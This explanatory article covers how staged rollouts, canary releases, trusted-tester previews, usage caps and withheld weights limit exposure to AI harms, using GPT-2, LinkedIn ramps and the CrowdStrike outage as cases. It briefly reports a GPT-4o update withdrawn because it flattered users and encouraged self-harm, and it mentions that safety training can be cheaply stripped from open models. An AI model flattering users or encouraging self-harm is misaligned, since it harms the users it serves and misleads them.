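# How staged rollouts, trusted-tester previews and usage caps buy time to respond to AI harms

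## What limited release is and how it is meant to buy time

AI developers often limit who can use a new model or feature, or how much they can use it. They give a model to selected companies before the public gets it, switch a feature on for one user in a hundred, or give everyone access with a daily message limit. These practices can all be called limited release. Tests before a launch never cover everything that millions of people will try, so some problems appear only in use. If they appear while the release is still small, they do less damage and leave more time to act.

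Software firms worked this way long before AI companies did. AI policy researchers later developed their own terms for it, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarizes. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient that runs from a fully closed model through gradual release, hosted access and downloadable models to full openness, with each point trading control against openness. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which people use a model only through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and withdraw access.

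### The response window and exposure

Suppose a supermarket chain starts selling a bagged salad that carries a harmful bacterium. Each of its 500 shops sells 200 bags a day, the batch lasts six days, and people eat the salad on the day they buy it. Without a recall, 600,000 customers will eat it. Half of them will have done so by the end of the third day, so the *response window*, the time from the start of a harm until action can no longer prevent most of it, is three days. But doctors need four days to trace the illness to the salad. This is the *detection time*, which for an AI product runs from the first harm to the moment the developer recognises it as a problem. The recall therefore comes a day too late and spares only 200,000 people.

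If the chain first tries the salad in five shops for a week, 4,000 people will have eaten it when the doctors report on the fourth day, instead of 400,000. *Exposure*, the number of people using a release multiplied by the time they use it, is a hundred times smaller. For AI products a natural unit is the user-day: 10,000 people with access to a chatbot for three days make 30,000 user-days. The trial also lengthens the response window, because almost everyone the full launch would have reached has yet to buy a bag. But it doesn't make the doctors any faster, and they may well need longer because they have a hundredth as many patients to go on. Having fewer users similarly limits what a small first stage of an AI model can show.

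A slow rollout helps only if the developer acts on early signals. An *early signal* is any evidence of a problem that reaches the developer before the rollout is complete. A *hold* is a decision to pause, slow or narrow the rollout because of such a signal, and a *rollback* returns users to the previous version.

### What each practice limits

| Practice | What the developer does | What it limits |
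|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Extends the release to more users in planned steps; when the steps are shares of users (say 1%, 10%, 50%), it is also called a percentage ramp | How many people have the release |
| Canary release | Sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first and compares it with the rest | How many people have the release |
| Trusted-tester preview | Gives early access to people or organisations of its choice | Who has it |
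| Vetted access tier | Keeps a stronger or less restricted version for approved users, as a lasting arrangement | Who has it |
| Usage cap | Sets a maximum per user, such as messages per day or turns per conversation | How much each person can do |
| Disabled features | Launches without certain functions, such as web access or running code | What the system can do |

A staged rollout usually ends at *general availability*, when any customer can use the release, but a vetted access tier may never reach that stage.

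A rough formula shows where each practice bites. The harm done before a fix is about

N × u × h × T

where N is the number of people with access, u is how much each of them uses the product per day, h is the average harm per unit of use, and T is the number of days from the first harm to the fix. Take a chatbot with a million users who each send 50 messages a day, and a fault that produces one harmful reply in every million messages. If the fix takes ten days, the fault produces 500 harmful replies. A ramp held at 1% of users brings that down to 5. A cap that cuts average use to 10 messages a day, with everyone admitted, brings it down to 100, and the two together leave a single harmful reply.

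Ramps and canary releases reduce N, caps reduce u, and disabled features reduce h. Vetting reduces N and usually h, since the developer picks people with little reason to do harm. None of these measures changes T, which depends on how quickly the developer notices and acts.

The formula treats all use as alike, but a cap affects only people who would have exceeded it. It prevents far more harm than the average suggests if the harm comes mainly from very long conversations, but little if a single message is enough to cause it. A determined attacker can also open several accounts, which is why identity checks often accompany limits on access.

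Developers tend to combine these limits. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies, and its 2025 report on their practices, *Frontier Mitigations*, describes a typical order of release. Access goes first to a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then to verified commercial customers with specific uses, then to researchers with credentials, and then to the public. The report also describes versions with looser safeguards for approved people, such as a model that discusses pathogens more freely with verified medical researchers working on vaccines. For systems that act on their own, it adds limits on the system itself: restricted network access, time limits on autonomous operation, and human approval of code before it runs.

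### Finding faults, reducing harm and giving others time

A limited release can do three different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

A limited release can reveal a fault while few people are exposed to it, but only if the early users behave roughly as later users will and the developer is watching. Hand-picked testers are a weak substitute for the public, since people chosen for their good character will seldom try what a fraudster would.

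Limited release can also reduce the harm done before a fix, even when nobody learns anything from the early stage. For example, a daily usage cap lowers the damage a fault does each day it goes unnoticed.

The last purpose of limited release is to give outsiders time to prepare, which may be necessary even when the product has no fault. A model that is good at finding security holes is working as intended when it finds one, but software makers need time to repair the hole before criminals have the same tool. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) drew the comparison with security researchers, who keep a newly found vulnerability secret until the affected company has had time to release a patch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls such preparation adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. According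 to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), society's defensive measures depend on the time between a laboratory telling governments about a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible actors.

A *defender-first window* is a period in which only those who protect systems have a new capability. A *substitute* is another model that gives a user a comparable capability while the first model is restricted. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that many arguments for withholding a powerful model rely on delay. If someone who would misuse the capability has a substitute, that delay can end before the developer chooses to end it.

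The three purposes can conflict. A tight cap on conversation length reduces harm but also hides faults that appear only in long conversations. A preview for security firms gives them time to prepare, but the developer learns almost nothing from it about how teenagers will use the model.

### Why published weights end all three

All of this depends on the model running on the developer's own computers, with users sending requests to it. But once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately.

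A model's host can monitor use, impose rate limits, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Toh and Jain conclude that the developer loses all of these abilities for each downloaded copy. Without monitoring, the developer no longer sees faults as they arise in use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source, which makes harm harder to prevent and to remedy.

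A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to enforce limits on harm. It cannot impose a message cap on someone else's machine, and users can remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The developer also cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it had published the weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month.

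Publishing a model's weights also ends preparation time, since defenders and attackers get the model on the same day. It can even cut short the time another developer gains by delaying its own release. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, so restricting a closed model can keep its capabilities scarce for roughly that long at most. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore treats the present as a short period in which societies can build defences while the threats from open models remain comparatively limited.

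A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first offer partial access, look for unexpected uses, and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible. Casper and colleagues list this staged approach among their open research problems. They also say that open weights allow independent safety research by outsiders more easily than hosted models do, and give the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example.

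### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release of an AI model was that of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI released the weights of four versions, which differed in their number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Because it worried about misuse, it published them one at a time over nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between stages gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

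OpenAI therefore limited the capability of the system. It released each model size to everybody at once and could not take it back, so it could withhold only the sizes it had not yet released.

OpenAI used the time between releases to support outside research. In May it published samples of text from all four sizes of the model so that others could train software to recognise machine-written text. By August, OpenAI reported, four research organisations were studying the newest public model and the unreleased full one under its legal agreement for sharing models. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre looked at what extremists could do with the model, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect the output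 after someone had retrained the model on a special subject. OpenAI said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan for the last stage.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and published its findings. In a Cornell survey, people had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase of 0.19 points made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury group had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far. It had found discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it added that it could not be aware of every threat.

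By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged approaches of their own. Between OpenAI's August stage and its last one, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its weights, in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling had built it, at an estimated cloud computing cost of about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on replication being difficult, that many interested parties could do what they had done, and that large models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text. OpenAI still completed its schedule, although larger models were public by then, because it wanted the field to have one full test case.

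The nine months worked reasonably well as a way to learn about the model before its full release, since the credibility scores and the extremism study bore directly on the decision. It is unclear whether they reduced harm, because the low level of misuse at the end is equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a model too weak to be worth misusing. Preparation fell short. In August OpenAI thought that a working detector of machine-written text would need at least 99.9% accuracy, but the detector it published in November reached about 95%, and the full-size substitute was already out by then.

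Contemporaries were similarly divided. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but doubted it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the process as practice. He said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and someone had to create them where none existed.

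### Whether small steps need staging

People kept using the term "staged release" after GPT-2, but its meaning grew vaguer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, discussed it in the post *Staged release* at a time when most leading models were available only through their developers' servers. By then the term could mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting few users first, or launching without some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data).

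Stein-Perlman was sceptical about the value of staged release against misuse, because new releases at the time rarely went far beyond what was already available and so had little need to be phased in. Stein-Perlman also thought staging would be superfluous for a company that tested well enough to draw out dangerous abilities, kept a safety margin in case the tests missed some, made its models hard to talk out of their rules, and monitored use. Staging matters more where companies do these things badly, and Stein-Perlman's impression was that none yet did them very well. It will also matter more once modest gains in capability could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked developers to release frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (extra software that lets a model plan and use tools), or else to give fuller access only to trusted users, or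 to so few others that the company can watch them closely.

One commenter pointed out that users normally build the scaffolding themselves, so a developer would struggle to forbid it. Another answered that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service can block some forms of it, at least for a short period of checking. The discussion also raised two questions on which the case for staging depends. The first was how much more capable the new model was. A commenter agreed that a model which does little more than its predecessors needs no staging, provided it has no unpatched weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. The second was the publication of weights, which staging at least postpones.

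That proviso matters more than it seems to, because Stein-Perlman's argument concerns misuse, where danger grows with capability. Faults of behaviour don't necessarily grow with capability. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew flattered users and gave bad advice, and a model can develop those faults without becoming more capable. So the argument against staging the release of small steps in capability applies, at best, to giving outsiders time to prepare, and not to finding faults early.

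The premise about small steps also failed in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the system card, the document that reports a model's test results, Anthropic called it a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases. For the first time, Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking an early version for harmful behaviour before opening it to wide internal use on February 24. It then decided not to make the model generally available and gave it only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, under the name Project Glasswing.

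Anthropic limited the release because the model worked so well, so the limit served purely to buy time to prepare. The limit was voluntary, as Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required it, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

Anthropic released its next model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for what Anthropic called "a small number of trusted partners". In September, Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

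## Percentage ramps in ordinary software

Gradual release is routine in ordinary software, unlike the exceptional releases of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that LinkedIn runs more than 5,000 experiments a year and introduces each one in steps. Companies that work at this pace have had to write down when to continue a rollout and when to stop, and a few have published data on the results. Their conditions are also favourable, because they run the servers, count most failures automatically and can often undo a change within minutes.

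### A canary release step by step

The standard account of canary releases is Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers who run online services. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

Once a new version has passed its tests, engineers install it on a small part of the service and send it a small share of the traffic, say 5%. The rest stays on the old version as the comparison group, or control. Ideally, engineers assign users to the two versions at random. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) explains that holidays, competitors' moves and other outside events then affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change itself. Comparing the whole service before and after the release is much less reliable, because an engineer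 who releases on a Monday, for example, would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The engineers also have to choose what to measure. Google advises using a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems users would notice. For a website, the share of failed requests and response time are good choices. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without hurting anybody, which causes false alarms. Staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

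Engineers need to measure each version separately. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the failure rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. Separate measurements would show a 20% failure rate for the new version and almost none for the old one. The measuring period also has to fit within the canary. Errors per hour can't be used to judge a 30-minute canary, because half of that hour passed before the canary began.

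If the canary does much worse than the control, the system pauses the release and returns the traffic to the old version, or it calls an engineer. Otherwise, the new version gets a larger share of the traffic. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google tool that checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. If the new version overloads a database that both versions use, both get worse and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum failure rate for the whole service.

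A cautious release has several such stages. The first is small and is used to catch obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages have enough users for subtler measures. Each stage must also last long enough for faults to appear. Some appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night will miss them. For slow jobs such as video encoding, a canary must last at least as long as one job. If a chatbot harms people only after three weeks of daily conversation, a two-day canary can't reveal the harm, whatever share of users it includes.

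Rollback is easy if the old version is still running, because engineers only have to redirect the traffic. But it doesn't reverse what the new version has already done. Google's estimate of the damage a canary prevents counts failed requests and explicitly leaves out incidents such as a data leak.

### How much exposure a ramp saves

Google's estimate assumes that engineers take about as long to detect and reverse a fault with a canary as without one. The estimated benefit comes entirely from exposing fewer people in the meantime, so it depends on how far the ramp has progressed when engineers act.

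Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes how an app's developer can spread an update over seven days, reaching 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and finally 100% of the users who have automatic updates switched on. Apple picks the early recipients at random. One percent-day of exposure means that 1% of users have the update for one day. For an app with a million users, that is 10,000 user-days.

Suppose a developer releases an update to 1% of users on day 1, 2% on day 2 and 5% on day 3, then stops a fault at the end of day 3. The total exposure is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 percent-days, where one percent-day means 1% of users exposed for one day. Releasing the update to everyone on day 1 would have led to 300 percent-days of exposure.

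| Fault stopped at the end of | Seven-day ramp (percent-days) | Immediate release (percent-days) | Ramp as share of immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 8 | 300 | 2.7% |
| Day 6 | 88 | 600 | 15% |
| Day 7 | 188 | 700 | 27% |
| Day 14 | 888 | 1,400 | 63% |
| Day 30 | 2,488 | 3,000 | 83% |

After day 7 the saving stays at 512 percent-days, or about five days of full exposure, whether the developer finds the fault in the second week or a year later. A ramp shorter than the detection time therefore saves little. If each step lasted a week instead of a day, a fault stopped on day 30 would have caused only 166 percent-days of exposure, or 5.5% of that from an immediate release. But useful features and repairs would then take six weeks to reach everybody.

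The table slightly overstates how much the ramp protects users. Anyone can download the new version by hand during Apple's phased release. A developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total, but pausing doesn't remove the update from phones that already have it. Pausing after day 3 still leaves 5% of users with the fault, which adds five percent-days of exposure every day until a repaired version arrives.

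Smith (2019), the developer of the step-counting app Pedometer++, used the schedule to release a change to its counting method that testing could not fully verify. The slow start exposed a few things to fix before the update reached everyone. Smith's next update, released without phases, reached around 80% of users in a couple of days. The table assumes that an immediate release reaches 100% of users on the first day, which is too high for phone apps. That figure fits a hosted chatbot better, because the developer can switch every user to a new model at once.

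### What measured ramps have caught

Companies seldom publish how many faults their ramps stop. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, cite an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that the food-delivery company CloudKitchens makes more than 80% of its service releases by canary, but this figure doesn't measure how well the practice works.

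Xu and colleagues found that LinkedIn staff chose for themselves what percentage of users would get a change at each step, and had used over 300 different sequences of percentages in 2015 alone. An average experiment went through four steps of about six days each. Staff kept experiments at 5% of users almost as long as at 50%, although the two stages serve different purposes. Early stages limit damage, while the 50% stage gives the most precise measurement because the groups with and without the change are equal in size.

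Xu and colleagues wrote an algorithm to decide when an experiment could move up. It calculates the risk of the next stage as

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in some measure, such as visits or revenue, r is the share of traffic the feature affects, and q is the share of users who would get it next. The function g equals r and h equals q, except that neither can fall below a set minimum, so a very bad effect counts as risky even if it affects few people. If the risk is clearly below the limit set for that measure, the experiment expands to share q. If the risk is clearly above the limit at every possible stage, the experiment stops.

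To test the algorithm, they replayed 484 past experiments that had each spent at least a week at 50%, using the data from that stage to simulate smaller ones. The algorithm flagged 9% of the experiments at the 1% stage, 3% at 5%, 4% at 10% and 13% at 25%. The other 71% reached 50%. So nearly half of the flagged experiments reached the 25% stage before the algorithm stopped them. Some of these may have skipped the 5% and 10% stages, because the algorithm always moves an experiment to the largest stage it judges safe.

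The 29% measures how often an automatic rule would have interrupted a release, not how many of the changes were faulty. The algorithm uses the absolute value of δ, so it treats a large improvement as a risk too, because LinkedIn had often seen apparent improvements turn out to be bad. Xu and colleagues think the flagged experiments were probably ones that people had designed to move the metrics. The sample also leaves out experiments that staff had abandoned before 50%, which may have included the worst. The share of real faults that a ramp catches therefore remains unknown.

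The replay suggests that problems show up quickly in familiar measures. With a full week of data at the 5% stage, the algorithm failed 10% of experiments, and it had failed four-fifths of these after one day. But its settings favour expansion. They allow up to a 20% chance of wrongly approving a risky step, against 1% for wrongly blocking a safe one, and if the results are still inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends moving to the next stage. LinkedIn could accept this risk because it had other systems for finding bad experiments quickly. A developer without such systems would be treating inconclusive results as a reason to expand.

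A small stage isn't always the cautious choice either. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% of users is too little to detect the loss, despite 140 percent-days of exposure (the percentage of users multiplied by the number of days). Two days at 50% would reveal it with 100 percent-days. Extra users also help more than extra days. When LinkedIn polled its staff, most thought two weeks at 5% was more likely to give a clear result than one week at 10%. Exposure is the same in both cases, but one week at 10% gives a much more precise answer, because for almost all of LinkedIn's measures the benefit of waiting shrinks sharply after the first week.

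Xia and colleagues describe Microsoft's experience with early users. Many companies release software in rings, first to employees, then to volunteers, then to everybody. Windows, for example, had two internal rings and three that outsiders could join. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, bloggers, developers and system administrators, who write useful reports but don't use the product as most people do. As a result, these rings can miss problems that affect other kinds of user.

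Metrics also vary so much from day to day that a phased rollout without a control group can reliably detect only large changes, of about 10% or more. Randomised experiments can often detect changes below 1%. Xia and colleagues therefore run an experiment inside each ring, which gives them a fair comparison as well as the volunteers' comments. Even so, a rare failure may not occur in a small ring.

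### Setting stage sizes from a harm budget

Apple's schedule doesn't adjust to early results, and LinkedIn's algorithm applies the same limit at every stage without adding up the harm across stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method that sets a single budget for harm across the whole release and sizes each stage by how much of that budget seems to be left.

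The developer first picks something measurable, such as the number of tasks a user completes. The effect on one user is the result with the new version minus the result with the old one, so harm is a negative number. R_T is the sum of these effects over everyone who has had the new version by the last stage, T. The budget B is negative too. If B is −500, the release may not cost users 500 completed tasks or more. Because results depend partly on chance, the developer also sets a tolerance δ (a different quantity from LinkedIn's δ), which is the highest acceptable probability of using up the budget. The requirement is

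P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ

With a tolerance of 5%, the release must stay within its budget with a probability of at least 95%.

Li and colleagues divide this requirement among the stages. Stage t gets its own tolerance, Δ_t, for the probability that it will exhaust the budget if the earlier stages haven't. The release stays within budget only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply:

(1 − Δ_1) × (1 − Δ_2) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

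If a rollout has ten equal stages and an overall risk tolerance of 5%, each stage can carry a risk of about 0.5%. A developer who expects to repair the feature during the rollout can allow less risk in the early stages or reserve part of the 5% for later.

Before each stage, the algorithm works out how many people to admit:

1. It estimates the average result under the old and new versions from all the users seen so far, and how uncertain each estimate is. Nobody gets both versions in the same stage, so the control group has to show what would have happened without the change.
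2. It predicts the running total of harm for any number of additional users. The prediction is a bell curve, which widens when the estimates are uncertain or users differ greatly from one another.
3. It picks the largest number for which the chance of exhausting the budget stays within the stage's tolerance. This only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no number is small enough, it admits nobody.

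Suppose a release with a budget of 500 lost tasks has used 100 of them. The best estimate is that each new user will lose one task, but the data are thin, and the algorithm has to allow for an average loss of four. With 400 tasks left, it admits 100 people. They lose 100 tasks between them, as expected, and their results narrow the uncertainty, so that the algorithm now has to allow for a loss of only two each. With 300 left, it admits 150. The stage grows even though the budget has shrunk, because the developer knows more. (The full calculation also includes chance differences between individual users.)

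The algorithm aims for 50% of users, where measurement is most precise, and the developer decides how to go from there to 100%. The first stage has no earlier results to learn from, so the algorithm uses an initial guess and a stated degree of uncertainty.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated releases of ten stages with 500 users each. With a tolerance of 5%, the budget ran out in about 1.2% of runs, and this held for several patterns of user results. They also applied it to a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating the individual users because privacy rules kept their data closed. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule under one particular budget and tolerance. It may therefore be possible to infer from a company's past ramps how much harm it was implicitly prepared to accept.

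The guarantee depends on assumptions that don't hold for many AI harms. One is that the developer sees the results of each stage before choosing the next. This holds for crashes, but emotional dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, and someone who follows bad medical or financial advice may not be harmed until months later. The algorithm would record these users as unharmed and admit more people.

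Another assumption is that one user's version doesn't affect anybody else. If someone uses the new version of a model to write scam messages or fake an image of another person, the victim may be in the control group or may not use the product at all. Harm to a victim outside the product isn't counted. Harm to a victim in the control group is counted against the old version, which makes the new one look safer by comparison.

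The harm per user must also not grow from stage to stage. In the simulation where the new version's effect got steadily worse, the method exceeded its tolerance, as Li and colleagues expected, because it sized each stage using milder results from earlier stages. Something similar would happen if users found a way around a new model's safeguards halfway through a rollout and shared it online.

Even if all these assumptions hold, adding up the effects means that a small benefit to thousands of people can cancel out a severe injury to one. This is acceptable when the outcome is revenue. A developer worried about suicides or break-ins would need a separate limit on them, and they would probably be too rare to estimate in the early stages.

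### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-known recent case of an update released without stages came from CrowdStrike, which sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a small update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Machines that received it in that time crashed, which is the kind of fault that a canary detects well.

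Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. But many of the affected machines ran essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and emergency call systems failed. At a September 2024 congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

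CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained patterns for the software to compare with activity on the computer. One pattern used a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to use the missing piece, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

The mismatch had been there since February. It went unnoticed because the tests and the earlier updates of this type accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. The program that checked updates before release also expected 21 pieces of information, so it passed the faulty update.

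CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages. New versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update skipped all of this because the company regarded it as configuration data, not code. It belonged to a category called Rapid Response Content, which was meant to spread knowledge of new attacks quickly. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the hearing that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day and sent each to all customers in one session. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in the fifth.

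That distinction between code and configuration is risky. Google has found that code and configuration releases together trigger most of its incidents. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* says the company aims to send every code and configuration change to its Azure cloud service through monitored stages. A ramp protects users only from the changes that go through it, and AI products can change without a new model, for instance when a developer rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

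Staging the update would have helped CrowdStrike. Machines crashed soon after receiving it, so the company could have seen the problem without subtle statistics. If it had sent the update to 1% of those machines and taken just as long to react, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that hadn't yet received it. Technicians initially had to repair the others by hand, and automated repairs began on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of the affected software was back online, allowing for normal weekly variation. Most of the damage therefore came after CrowdStrike had acted. The time available to respond to a fault like this is shorter than the time the company took to withdraw the update, and releasing an update to a small group of machines first limits the damage far more than withdrawing it quickly.

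CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added checks for the mismatch and broadened its tests. It also began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages, starting with a canary and moving outward through successive rings. The company waits at each ring to gather data and rolls the update back if problems appear. Meyers said that CrowdStrike now treated this content as code, which he didn't believe was standard in the industry. But Swalwell pointed out in his prepared statement that Symantec, another security company, had already begun releasing updates in increments after a faulty one crashed its customers' computers in 2007.

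Customers can now also choose to receive this content early, at general availability, later, or not at all. Meyers advised them to use early access for test machines and to consider waiting for critical systems. But he warned that customers who wait won't have the latest information about attackers, and CrowdStrike can't override their choice, even for an urgent threat.

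## What a small first stage can detect in an AI model

AI models rarely fail as visibly as the CrowdStrike update did. A server records a harmful answer as a successful request, just as it does a good one, and the failure rate and response time that engineers monitor for a website don't change.

### Why harmful answers are hard to count

Developers mostly use another language model, called a grader, to judge whether answers are harmful, and graders make mistakes. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Out of a million answers, it would flag at most ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A canary that compares how often the old and new versions are flagged would therefore mostly compare the grader's errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's automatic labels may be imprecise for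 rare behaviours, though still useful for showing the direction of a change.

User complaints are the other main source of evidence, but many harms lead to no complaints. Some users like the harmful behaviour, as OpenAI's small trials of the flattering GPT-4o update suggested, so satisfaction scores can rise. In other cases the victim isn't a user. Someone who loses money to a machine-written scam doesn't know which model wrote the message and has no reason to contact its developer.

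People who misuse a model on purpose also try not to be noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation may. A fraudster can also wait until the first stage, when the developer watches most closely, is over, since general availability may be only a week or two away.

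Finally, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Ordinary software usually fails again when it gets the same input, so engineers can learn a good deal from one trial per input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models, without using tricks to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Testers in a small first stage may ask a particular question only once, and one safe answer is weak evidence that the next thousand people who ask it will all get safe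 answers.

### The rule of three

If a first stage of n independent trials ends with no known harms, the true rate of harm may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It follows from the chance of seeing no harms in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if p is the true probability of harm in each trial. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

If 10,000 people try a new model and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 people harmed in a release to a million. To rule out a harm that affects more than one person in a million, the developer would need three million users without a case, three times the size of that release.

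Counting messages instead of people gives a more encouraging result. If those 10,000 people send 50 messages a day each, a single day without a harmful answer implies a rate below about one in 170,000 messages, but only if the grader misses nothing and the messages are independent. Messages from one person tend to be alike. If a fault affects only people in a mental health crisis, half a million messages from 10,000 people are still a sample of only 10,000 people.

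Small tests are useful for finding common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents on simulated customers before releasing them to real ones. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. These tests caught failed calls to the bank's tools and a server set up without the component that interprets such calls. However, by the rule of three, a fault that occurs in 3% of conversations could still produce no failures in a batch of 100.

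Most AI harms already occur at some low rate, so the developer often has to detect an increase instead of a first case, which takes even more data. Suppose an old model breaks a content rule in 10 of every 100,000 answers and the new one does so in 20. The developer needs about 235,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, according to a standard sample-size calculation.

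### How much harm occurs before the fix

A simple model shows how much harm staging can and can't prevent when the developer relies on reports. Suppose a full release has N users, who suffer harm at a rate of h per user per day. (This h combines the amount of use and the harm per use, which the earlier formula kept separate.) A fraction f of the users has access. People report a share q of the harms to the developer, who needs k reports to recognise a pattern and then takes L days to fix the problem.

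On average, k/q harms occur before the developer has k reports. While the developer works on the fix, the people with access suffer another f × N × h × L harms. The expected total is therefore

k/q + f·N·h·L

Staging reduces only the second term. The first stays the same because the developer needs the same number of reports, however slowly they come in. The average time to recognition is k/(q·f·N·h) days, so recognition takes a hundred times as long in a stage with a hundredth of the users.

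In a hypothetical example, a fault would harm 100 people a day in a full release. One victim in ten reports the harm, the developer needs five reports, and the fix takes three days.

| Release | Average time to recognition | Harms before recognition | Harms during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Half a day | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 10% of users until recognition | 5 days | 50 | 30 | 80 |
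| 1% of users until recognition | 50 days | 50 | 3 | 53 |
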